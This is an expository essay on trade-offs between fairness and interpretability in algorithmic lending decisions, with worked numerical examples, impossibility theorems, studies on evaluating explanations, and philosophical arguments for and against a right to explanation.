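If the lender keeps the repayment rate at 90% in both groups and also gives them the same true positive rate, t, the identity makes the false positive rate 0.394t in group A and 0.181t in group D. Group A's rate is more than double group D's, whatever t is. When base rates differ, all three measures can be equal across the groups only if PPV is 1, meaning that no approved borrower defaults and both false positive rates are zero. Perfect prediction would achieve this, as would lending only to people who were certain to repay, provided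 that the lender approved the same share of good payers in each group.

The lender could instead satisfy equalized odds and give up predictive parity. For example, it could approve a random 63% of high-income applicants in group A and none of the low-income ones. In group D, it would approve all high-income applicants and a random 13% of low-income ones.

| | Group A, current rule | Group D, current rule | Group A, lotteries | Group D, lotteries |
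|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 350 | 150 | 221 | 196 |
| True positive rate | 80.8% | 43.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| False positive rate | 31.8% | 7.9% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Repayment rate among approved | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80.5% |

The error rates now match, but approved applicants in group D default nearly twice as often as those in group A. Anyone at the lender who noticed this would have a reason to treat the two groups' approvals differently.

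Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose the lender scores each applicant by the chance of repayment, which is 0.9 for a high income and 0.5 for a low one. These scores are calibrated because, in each group, 90% of people who score 0.9 repay, as do 50% of those who score 0.5. But good payers average 0.82 in group A and 0.67 in group D, while defaulters average 0.63 and 0.53. They showed that calibrated scores can have the same averages in both groups, for good payers and for defaulters, only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

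The reason is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of good payers and x the average score of defaulters, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then each group must satisfy

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or equivalently p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

Two different values of p can satisfy this with the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even if the conditions are relaxed slightly, the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies equally to a loan officer working without a computer.

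The lotteries also violate individual fairness if people with the same income count as similar, because a high-income applicant is certain of a loan in group D but has only a 63% chance in group A. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a general version of this argument for demographic parity. If a model's predictions differ between groups, any adjustment that equalises them must depend on group membership, so some people with identical features and predictions will get different decisions. Their review cites theoretical work showing that group and individual fairness are incompatible except in trivial cases.

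That conclusion assumes that similarity depends only on features other than the protected attribute. If the similarity measure corrected for past discrimination, as in Binns's argument, the two kinds of fairness could agree. The review also mentions researchers who attribute apparent conflicts to biased data rather than to mathematics.

Many of the methods in the review seek a compromise by training a model to minimise its prediction errors plus two penalties, one for gaps between groups and one for treating similar people differently. A developer can trade one kind of fairness against the other by changing the weights on the penalties, but the review found little guidance on how to set them. Researchers have tested most of these methods on the same few datasets, such as COMPAS, so the size of the trade-off on other data is uncertain.

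### Testing interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of evaluation that differ in how closely they resemble real use. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the actual task. The lender could give its loan officers real applications, with and without explanations, and count how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim would also have the lender test how much human-written explanations help. Application-grounded evaluation provides the most direct evidence available, but it takes experts' time, and what helps loan officers may not help doctors.

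Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. These experiments are cheaper and can include more people. However, the simplified task may leave out whatever makes the real one difficult, and people may pick the explanation that sounds better rather than the one that helps them more.

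In functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher calculates a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list, without using human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, because otherwise researchers don't know whether a better score means that people understand the model better.

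Researchers seldom run those experiments. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 used terms that suggested testing with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had done it. The true share is probably higher, since the search covered only titles and abstracts. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Studies that did recruit people were often weak. Many simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable, and 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

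Three properties recur in this research: sparsity, simulatability and faithfulness. Sparsity is the easiest to measure because it means using few features or rules. The lender's rule uses only one feature. A rule based on a secret "risk index" from another company would be just as sparse, but applicants would learn nothing from it. It is also unclear how to compare a model that uses few features with one that relies on a few typical cases.

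Researchers can test simulatability by asking people to predict a model's output, but predicting an output is different from noticing that it is wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the model, even if no one can understand the explanation. A printout of every parameter in a neural network would be perfectly faithful but useless to an applicant. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) therefore advises against using faithfulness as the only criterion. Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because researchers rarely know the true reasons for a complex model's output and so cannot check an explanation against them. They use indirect tests instead,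 such as removing the features that an explanation ranks highest, retraining the model and measuring how much its performance drops.

These indirect tests often give conflicting results. *DocXEval* (2026) used several faithfulness metrics to rank explanation methods for models that process documents, and two of the metrics did not correlate with the others. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), such metrics differ in the claim they attribute to an explanation, the comparisons used to check that claim, and the way the results are combined.

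That paper's case study is the notice that a lender sends to a refused applicant. Suppose the notice gives low income as the reason. If an auditor changes the applicant's income to a high one, the decision always changes, so the explanation looks entirely faithful. If the auditor instead substitutes the income of a randomly chosen applicant, the decision changes only half the time. The first test suits an applicant who wants to know what would have brought approval. The second measures how much the decision depends on income across all applicants, which may interest a regulator more.

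### Disagreement between explanations

Different explanation methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 of them had encountered these conflicts. One of them described a loan refusal for which one explanation treated bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another treated it as a reason to approve.

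To measure the problem, Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. For images, the rankings from LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when the features were regions of the image, but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

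The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with explanation methods and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an ad hoc rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same features and treat missing features the same way before concluding that a method has failed. They also cite an impossibility result showing that no feature attribution method can satisfy linearity, completeness and a form of faithfulness at once. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, as SHAP's do. Interpretability criteria can therefore conflict,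 as fairness criteria can, although the conflicts in interpretability are less well known.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that two methods can agree and both be unfaithful, so agreement does not prove quality either.

Even a single explanation method can give different answers. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and grouped their ages into bands before passing them to the model. Depending on the bands, the credit SHAP gave to age changed substantially for 45% to 94% of the 120 people studied, while their predicted class stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel reran each method on the same cases. The order of the features hardly changed, however, so a letter listing the main reasons for a refusal would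 be more reliable than one giving exact credits. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that the same method can also give different attributions for models that make the same predictions. A lender that replaced its model might therefore give applicants different reasons even if its decisions stayed the same.

### Choosing a measure

Choosing a fairness measure means deciding which inequalities matter most. Equalized odds would help the good payers in group D whom the lender now refuses, while predictive parity ensures that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups. More data on the 1,000 applicants would not settle which is more important. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and shows that the effect of unequal error rates depends on how a prediction is used. Suppose courts add two years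 to the sentence of anyone with a high-risk rating, and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher in one group. People in that group who would not have reoffended then serve about five months longer on average than their counterparts in the other group. If a high-risk rating brought extra support instead, the same gap would mean that more of them received it.

An auditor can also abuse the choice of measure by picking whichever one makes a system look best. Ferrara and colleagues recommend reporting every measure tested.

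The right measure of interpretability depends on who has to understand what. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest considering whether someone needs to understand a whole model or a single decision, how much time they have, and how much they already know. An applicant refused a loan needs to understand one decision, so the lender could test whether applicants can say what would have changed it. A regulator looking for discrimination may have hours to study the whole model, so a better test would be whether the regulator can predict its decisions in new cases. A developer looking for faults most needs explanations that are faithful to the model.

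Once the lender has decided who an explanation is for and what purpose it serves, experiments can show which explanation works best. Whether wrongly refusing an applicant matters more than equal repayment rates is a moral question that experiments can't settle. Deciding whose understanding counts is also partly a moral choice, since an explanation that suits loan officers may leave applicants unable to challenge a refusal.

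## Whether a system can meet one demand without the other

A system can meet either demand without the other if fairness concerns outcomes. Fair procedures are harder to separate from interpretability, because people can check some of what makes a procedure fair only if they can see how it works. Informational fairness cannot be separated from explanation, because it consists of explaining decisions to people.

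### Fair outcomes

The lender's income rule is easy to understand, but it fails demographic parity because the lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group D under it. Suppose the lender replaces the rule with a score from another company, which keeps the formula secret. Nobody at the lender can explain why one applicant scores higher than another, but the lender now approves 250 of the 500 applicants in each group. This satisfies demographic parity, and anyone with a list of decisions and group labels can verify it by counting.

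Interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for parity of outcomes, as the income rule and the secret score show. Deck and colleagues use similar counterexamples against sweeping claims that explainable AI brings fairness.

The argument extends to other measures of outcomes, though counting is not always enough to check them. The lender still could not check equalized odds, even by reading the formula, because it lacks facts about the refused applicants. To check individual fairness, an auditor could submit invented pairs of similar applications to the secret score and compare the results, but could not test every possible pair. Anyone who reads the income rule can see that it treats people with the same income level alike. An opaque system can also satisfy individual fairness, but this is much harder to prove.

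A count of past decisions is also of little use for predicting future ones. If next year's applicants have different incomes, anyone can calculate the income rule's approval rates in advance from the income figures, but the lender would have to run the secret score on the new applicants to find its rates.

The count also doesn't show which 250 people in group D got loans. They could be poor credit risks, as in the objection by Hardt and colleagues. The lender could check by looking up the incomes of the people it approved, again without knowing the formula.

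### Fair procedures

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) traces research on it to a 1975 book by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker about people's reactions to legal disputes. Disputants were willing to give up control over the verdict if they could control how they presented their case and had enough time to present it. Gerald Leventhal later extended the idea to workplaces and other organisations, and proposed six components of a fair procedure. The table applies them to the lender.

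| Component | What outsiders can check | What requires insight into the process |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the same procedure for everyone, at all times | Whether identical test applications get identical answers | Which differences between applicants count as relevant |
| Bias suppression: no vested interest or prejudice | Gaps in approval rates between groups | What goal the lender set for the model, and who profits from it |
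| Accuracy: correct information, properly used | How many approved applicants repay | What the lender has on file about an applicant, and how it affects the decision |
| Correctability: a way to put mistakes right | Whether an appeal exists and how often appeals succeed | The reasons for a refusal, which tell an applicant what to appeal against |
| Representativeness: attention to the views of the groups affected | Whether the lender consulted them | Whether their views changed anything |
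| Ethicality: conformity with moral standards | Whether changing only the group on a test application changes the answer | Which facts and proxies the decision relies on, and why the lender finds them acceptable |

Consistency is the easiest component to check from outside, and software usually does well on it. Ethicality is among the hardest. For example, a test that changes only the applicant's group would miss a model that uses postcodes as a proxy for group. The other four fall in between, because outsiders can see that a safeguard exists or that something has gone wrong, but not why.

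A readable rule can still be unfair. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes an Australian government system, widely known as Robodebt, that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system estimated this by averaging their annual income over the year. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the system would assume an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 without work. Many people with seasonal or insecure jobs received notices for debts they did not owe.

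The method could be stated in one sentence and applied to everyone in the same way, so it was interpretable and consistent, but it was inaccurate. Its interpretability did help later, because once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without detailed information about their own notices.

Vredenburgh also gives an example of an opaque procedure. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex proprietary model for rating teachers, and used its ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. Dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Even if every rating was right, they had no good way to decide whether to appeal, so the procedure fell short on correctability.

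People can understand a procedure without understanding the model it uses. The lender could publish the goal it set for the secret score, the data it collects, the error rates it has measured and the results of appeals without revealing the formula. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses proposals for this kind of transparency. Such disclosures give people grounds to object to a system as a whole, but they are much less useful to an applicant who wants to challenge the reasoning behind one refusal.

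Some definitions of procedural fairness include transparency, so under them a wholly opaque procedure cannot be fair. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), a study of the lending platform Kiva, lists transparency alongside consistency, perceived legitimacy and autonomy. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* counts transparency and a right to explanation among the requirements of procedural fairness. Leventhal's list leaves open whether a wholly opaque procedure can be fair.

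Participants in the Kiva study repeatedly raised the theme of autonomy. They debated whether the platform should choose the order in which lenders see loans or let lenders sort the loans themselves. Clearly explaining the platform's ranking formula would not have given lenders that choice.

Leventhal's components are also criteria for what people perceive as fair. Colquitt and colleagues explain that organisational researchers call an act just if most people see it that way. People tend to think better of a procedure when they like its result. In two employee surveys that Colquitt and colleagues cite, ratings of procedures and outcomes correlated at 0.72 and 0.74. A favourable opinion of the lender's procedure may therefore partly reflect who got a loan.

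### Explanation as part of fairness

An interpretable model does not guarantee informational fairness. A lender that used the income rule could easily explain its refusals, but it would still be unfair in this sense if it gave no reasons for them.

An opaque model does not necessarily prevent informational fairness. Buijsman describes a health insurer that uses AI to screen claims. The insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough. Employees assess the rest without the AI's help and approve many of them. Every rejection therefore comes from a person who can explain it. On this view, informational fairness requires an explainable decision, which is possible even when part of the process is opaque.

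The lender could copy this arrangement, but it would need to watch who gets the automatic approvals. Suppose the secret score immediately approved 300 people in group A and 50 in group D, leaving loan officers to examine 200 applications from group A and 450 from group D. The officers might give good reasons for every refusal, but group D would still face far more scrutiny. The lender would have to count the applications examined in each group to see this, because the explanations would not show it.

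Philosophers and psychologists give different accounts of why explanation matters to fairness. In one, described in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), an explanation helps someone assess whether the procedure was just, and that assessment then affects their view of the outcome. On this account, explanation is valuable as evidence, and better evidence could replace it.

An older idea is that justice must be seen to be done. Deepak P and colleagues quote this line from the English judge Lord Hewart, who wrote it in a 1924 case about a motorcyclist convicted of dangerous driving after a collision. The magistrates' clerk belonged to a law firm acting against the motorcyclist in a claim over the same collision, and had left the courtroom with the magistrates when they went to consider their verdict. The magistrates said they had not consulted the clerk, but Hewart's court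 still quashed the conviction.

The court treated visible fairness as a requirement in its own right, since it did not need to find that the clerk had influenced anyone. But the ruling supports the case for open procedures more directly than the case for interpretable models. The problem was the clerk's apparent conflict of interest, which an explanation of the magistrates' reasoning would not have fixed. Explanations can also mislead, as when a lender writes persuasive letters that make arbitrary refusals look fair. The maxim requires justice to be done as well as seen, so an explanation satisfies it only if it accurately describes how the decision was made.

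Buijsman cites more recent arguments along these lines. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie hold that defendants should have a chance to speak and present evidence even when a court would reach the right result without hearing them. Seth Lazar argues that the use of AI gives some people power over others, and that this power lacks democratic legitimacy without explanations, no matter how good the results are.

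Two lenders could make the same 1,000 decisions, all correct, while only one explains its refusals. Anyone who thinks the other lender wrongs its applicants regards explanation as part of fairness, because the lenders differ in nothing else. Someone who regards explanation only as a means to other ends would first ask what the applicants had lost.

### The case against requiring interpretability

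*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) challenges the widespread belief that opaque algorithms pose a special "black box problem". Krishnan first argues that "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a given technical feature provides it. She then argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that these ends do not always require anyone to interpret the algorithm. She concludes that insisting on interpretability confuses one possible solution with the problem and overlooks other solutions.

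Knowing what caused an output is different from knowing what justifies it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of Krishnan's paper, compares giving a causal account of a neural network to answering a question by describing how one's neurons are firing. Likewise, an applicant might read a full printout of the secret score's arithmetic and still not know why the refusal was reasonable.

According to Buijsman, Krishnan considers three goals that interpretability might serve and offers another way to achieve each. A decision-maker can justify relying on a model by showing that it is reliable. Auditors can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes, and developers can reduce it with methods that do not require an interpretable model. People can combine a model's output with their own judgement if they know which features the model considered.

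Reliability requires more than a good test score. Buijsman cites Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who defend the use of opaque but reliable AI in medicine. They argue that a system rating people's criminality from photographs of their faces would be unreliable even if it did well in tests, because experts do not regard facial structure as an indicator of criminality. So even this defence of opaque models requires some knowledge of what goes into them. Nobody could apply its standard to the lender's secret score, for example, without knowing what information the score uses.

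Krishnan's case is strongest on discrimination. The secret score supports her there, because one can verify demographic parity by counting outcomes, without any explanation. But outcome data cannot settle the matter for very small groups, and, as Ferrara observed, equal approval rates can hide some features that favour a group and others that penalise it. Outcome data also don't help an applicant who accepts every fact on file and disagrees only with the lender's conclusion. Buijsman argues that such a person needs to know the reasoning to answer it.

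Buijsman's main objection is that an accurate model does not ensure accurate decisions when people use it alongside their own judgement. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time, while those who saw the output of an AI system with 86% accuracy were right only 53.9% of the time, largely because they kept their original answer 72% of the time when it differed from the system's. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

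These results weaken the argument that reliability is enough, but they do not show that explanations would solve the problem. As Buijsman acknowledges, most experiments have found little or no improvement when people also see which features mattered. He takes this as evidence against Krishnan's third suggestion and argues that current explanation methods fail to give people real understanding. A few studies, however, found that people relied less blindly on AI when researchers designed explanations to make its answers easy to check. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, there is no outcome-based objection to it.

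Krishnan's conclusion is more modest than her title suggests. She writes, in a passage Pedeferri quotes, that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Her argument does not rule out ends that only an explanation can serve, and Vredenburgh claims to have found one.

### The case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. A right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives. The burden it imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

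The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to tell decision-makers what they want from the rules, plan their lives to meet the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Vredenburgh illustrates the loss of all three abilities with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns the charge against him.

Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. Their decision-makers have power over others and may misuse it or misunderstand what people need. Vredenburgh argues that these institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves. For example, it is illegitimate to punish someone who had no chance to obey the law, and a competition is unfair if some competitors can find out what it takes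 to win much more easily than others.

Decision-makers therefore owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can criticise the rule or its application. The lender could say that it approves only high-income applicants because 90% of them repay, compared with 50% of the rest. A causal explanation describes what generally leads to the result the rule rewards, in this case loan repayment. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it concerns repayment rather than the lender's decision. Vredenburgh thinks causal explanations discourage gaming because they encourage people to become better borrowers rather than to improve a proxy.

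One objection is that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. No employer explained its decision, but this evidence was enough for his father to file discrimination complaints.

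Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do. Someone who learns that they were rejected for a job because of a poor credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, let alone that it may be a bad proxy. To challenge the decision, they need to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

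This reply is only partly convincing on discrimination, because a regulator with expert staff could act on the evidence on everyone's behalf. Vredenburgh accepts something close to this in describing US discrimination law, under which an employer must justify a practice that produces a troubling statistical pattern. But a regulator cannot do an applicant's planning for them. Someone who hopes to qualify for a loan in two years needs to know what the lender will look for, and an audit showing equal approval rates would not provide that information.

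The other main objection is that useful explanations would be too burdensome to provide. Simple explanations may leave out what matters, detailed ones may be too hard for most people to use, and tailoring one to each person would demand too much of decision-makers. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules and give people free access to experts who can help them use it. Welfare caseworkers used to provide this help in Indiana. When the state automated eligibility decisions, people received notices for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had anyone to tell them which document or signature was missing.

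The high-level description of a complex model might come from a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin's objection about faithfulness then applies again, since an applicant refused because of something the simpler model left out would get a misleading explanation.

Vredenburgh accepts that some processes may be hard to summarize accurately, and says the response should depend on what the decision distributes. If it distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to meet its rules. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided it leaves everyone equally well placed. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when comparing US laws. On that view, the lender's secret score could violate applicants' rights even though it approves 250 people in each group.

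Cordasco and Véliz, however, argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation. They say an explanation can serve self-advocacy only if it is true and people can check it independently. In some decisions, the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way, and they argue that demanding such explanations would make these decisions less accurate. Legality, fairness or trust may still, in their view, require a full explanation in particular cases. Their objection does not apply to the lender's income rule, because its criterion is fixed in advance, but it might apply to a model that searches applicants' letters for new signs of creditworthiness.

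In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further and argue that no such right exists in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by MINT Research, a group both are affiliated with, they argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

Vredenburgh also describes cases in which explanations do little good. An explanation of why the state refused someone benefits is of little use if that person cannot appeal. If only a few routes lead to a good job or a decent income, creating more may be better than advising people on how to compete for the existing ones.

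### All four combinations

The table gives an example of each combination for two kinds of fairness. "Outcomes" means demographic parity, and "procedure" means Leventhal's six components. The insurer counts as procedurally fair on Buijsman's assessment, which depends on employees reviewing claims independently of the model. The table omits informational fairness because an unexplained decision cannot have it.

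| | Interpretable | Not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Outcomes: a lender publishes a rule that approves the 250 highest earners in each group. Procedure: a lender publishes its income rule and the reasons for it, consults both groups, verifies incomes and corrects mistakes on appeal. | Outcomes: a secret score approves 250 applicants in each group. Procedure: an insurer pays some claims automatically using an opaque model, but employees decide and explain every rejection. |
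| Unfair | Outcomes: the income rule approves 70% of group A and 30% of group D. Procedure: Robodebt spreads annual income evenly over the year and demands money that people do not owe. | Outcomes: a secret score approves 350 applicants in group A and 150 in group D. Procedure: a school system dismisses teachers using ratings that nobody can explain to them. |

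## When making a model simpler makes it less fair

A rule can be both readable and fair, but making it more readable can make it less fair. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018), which Deepak P and colleagues cite, proves this for a large class of simple rules. Developers often make a model interpretable by using fewer features or by sorting people with a short decision tree. Both methods put people who differ into the same category and give them the same score, and the proof shows how this harms a disadvantaged group.

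### The model

Each applicant has a feature vector x, which is a list of yes-or-no facts such as whether the applicant has a high income. Each also belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f(x) gives the applicant's true "productivity", meaning whatever the decision-maker is looking for. For the lender, f is the chance of repayment, so f(high income) = 0.9 and f(low income) = 0.5. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that group makes no difference to f among people with the same features:

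f(x, A) = f(x, D)

Group D's disadvantage is that fewer of its members have the features that lead to a high f. Let μ(x, A) be the share of all applicants who belong to group A and have features x. The disadvantage condition is that whenever f(x) > f(x′),

μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D)

The condition means that the ratio of A members to D members rises with f. The lender's applicants meet it, because the ratio is 350 to 150 among people with high incomes and 150 to 350 among people with low incomes.

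A scoring rule divides the applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score, the average of f over the people in it. The decision-maker admits cells in order from highest score to lowest until it has admitted a fraction r of all applicants. If only part of the last cell fits, the decision-maker picks people from that cell at random.

A rule simplifies f if at least one cell mixes people with different values of f. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call such a rule simple if every cell is a "cube", a set formed by fixing some features and leaving the rest open. "Low income, in any job, from either group" is a cube, but "low income or no job" is not. Dropping features from a model always produces cubes, and so does a decision tree that tests one feature at a time. Their psychological reason for the definition is that people find a category like "red cars" more natural than "things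 that are red or cars".

They judge a rule by its efficiency (the average f of the people admitted) and its equity (the share of those people who belong to group D). One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate, and better on both at one or more rates. Anyone who values both would then prefer it, however they weigh them.

The proofs also assume that both groups contain people with every combination of features, and that different sets of applicants never have the same average f by coincidence. The lender's round numbers produce such coincidences, but tiny changes to the numbers would remove the coincidences and barely affect the results below.

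### Two theorems and a worked example

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that every simple rule can be strictly improved. Their second is that when a rule simplifies f and ignores group membership, splitting each of its cells by group increases efficiency but reduces equity.

Suppose the lender has money for 500 loans and 1,000 applicants, so r = 0.5. The simplest rule ignores income and puts all the applicants in one cell. The table compares this rule with three alternatives.

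| Rule for choosing 500 applicants | Approved applicants who repay (efficiency) | Approvals that go to group D (equity) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore income and draw all 500 at random | 70% | 50% |
| Approve the 150 high-income applicants in group D, then draw 350 of the others at random | 73.5% | 58.8% |
| Rank applicants by their group's average alone | 78% | 0% |
| Approve all 500 high-income applicants | 90% | 30% |

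The second row illustrates the improvement theorem. Of the 150 applicants whom the lender approves first, 135 repay. The other 850 applicants include 565 who would repay and 350 members of group D, so a random draw of 350 yields about 233 who would repay and 144 members of group D. The 500 approved applicants therefore include about 368 who would repay and 294 members of group D. The new rule beats the random draw on both measures at every admission rate below 100%.

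The proof works in a similar way. A cube either fixes the group or leaves it open, so each cell contains either one group only or the same combinations of features from both groups. Suppose some cell contains both groups and people with different values of f. Some of its best applicants must then belong to group D. The decision-maker can move a few of these group D applicants into their own cell, ranked ahead of the old one. Their f is higher than the old cell's average, so admitting them earlier raises efficiency, and because they belong to group D, it also raises equity.

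The harder case is a rule whose mixed cells each contain only one group. Here Kleinberg and Mullainathan need the disadvantage condition. It implies that, over any set of two or more feature combinations, group A has a higher average f than group D, because A's members are more concentrated in the combinations with higher f. If the rule divided both groups into cells in the same way, members of A in a mixed cell would score higher than members of D with identical features. Even if the rule divides group D differently, some members of A must still score higher than members of D with the same features, because the scores of D's members must average out to the group's true average. Moving a few of those A members down, a few of the D members up, or both, improves the rule.

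The third row of the table illustrates the incentive theorem. A lender that ignores income but knows each applicant's group knows that 78% of group A would repay, compared with 62% of group D. If it cares only about repayment, it will give all 500 loans to group A. A lender that knows incomes has no incentive to favor group A, because a high-income applicant has a 90% chance of repaying in either group. The proof uses the same fact about averages, that splitting a mixed cell by group always gives the group A part a higher score than the group D part.

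Group membership can even predict suitability better than a real qualification does. In a version of one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, an applicant is suitable if they meet at least two of three criteria. Groups A and D are the same size, and 90% of people in group A and 10% in group D meet each criterion. A decision-maker wants to admit half of the applicants but can check only one fact about each. If they admit everyone who meets a particular criterion, 91.0% of those admitted will be suitable. If they admit everyone in group A instead, 97.2% will be, even though group membership is not one of the criteria.

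Kleinberg and Mullainathan link this result to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly where these policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

### Which complex rules are fairer

The improvement theorem guarantees that some more complex rule beats a simple one on both measures, but many complex rules do not. The lender's income rule, for example, uses more information than the random draw and raises repayment from 70% to 90%, but it cuts group D's share of the loans from 50% to 30%.

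No rule based on income alone can do better than the random draw on both measures. With 500 loans to make, a lender that approves a fraction a of high-income applicants must approve a fraction 1 − a of low-income ones. The repayment rate is then 50 + 40a per cent and group D's share is 70 − 40a per cent, so any gain on one measure brings an equal loss on the other. The rule in the second row avoids this trade-off only because it uses group membership.

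Using group membership in this way may be illegal when the group is a race or a sex. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain that US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means discriminating intentionally or explicitly taking a protected characteristic into account, as the improved rule does. Disparate impact means using a policy that looks neutral but has an unjustified or avoidable effect on a group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that "group" may stand for something an institution can lawfully consider, such as coming from a deprived area, and that lawmakers should know the drawbacks of banning the use of group membership.

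The improved rule also treats similar people differently. A high-income applicant in group D is certain to get a loan, while one in group A has a 41% chance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that for some rules in a slightly broader class than the simple ones, every improvement involves a lottery among people with the same features in the same group.

Whether the improved rule is fairer depends on the measure. Equity in this model rises with group D's share, so a lender that approved nobody from group A would get a perfect score. The random draw satisfies demographic parity exactly, with an expected approval rate of 50% in each group, while the improved rule approves 41.2% of group A and 58.8% of group D. Someone who wants equal rates would therefore consider the random draw fairer, but would still have a reason to use more information. If the lender approved 250 high-income applicants from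 group A, all 150 from group D and 100 low-income applicants from group D, the approval rates would stay equal and 82% of borrowers would repay.

The theorem also doesn't give the size of the improvement. The proof moves only a few people at a time, so the gain from replacing a particular simple rule might be too small to matter.

### Agarwal's version

Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, objects to the equity measure because he thinks a perfectly accurate model should count as perfectly fair. He proposes a weighted sum of mistakes instead. Mistakes that hurt group D (refusing a good payer in D or approving a future defaulter in group A) get at least as much weight as refusing a good payer in A or approving a future defaulter in D. If all the weights are equal, fairness is the same as accuracy. The more the weights differ, the closer the measure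 comes to affirmative action.

Suppose mistakes that hurt group D count double, and a lower score is better. The income rule then scores 510, the improved rule 613, the random draw 710, and ranking by group average 840. The income rule is the fairest of the four, although it gives group D only 30% of the loans. By this measure, ignoring income makes the lender's decisions both less accurate and less fair, and the lender could fix both problems by using income, without using group membership.

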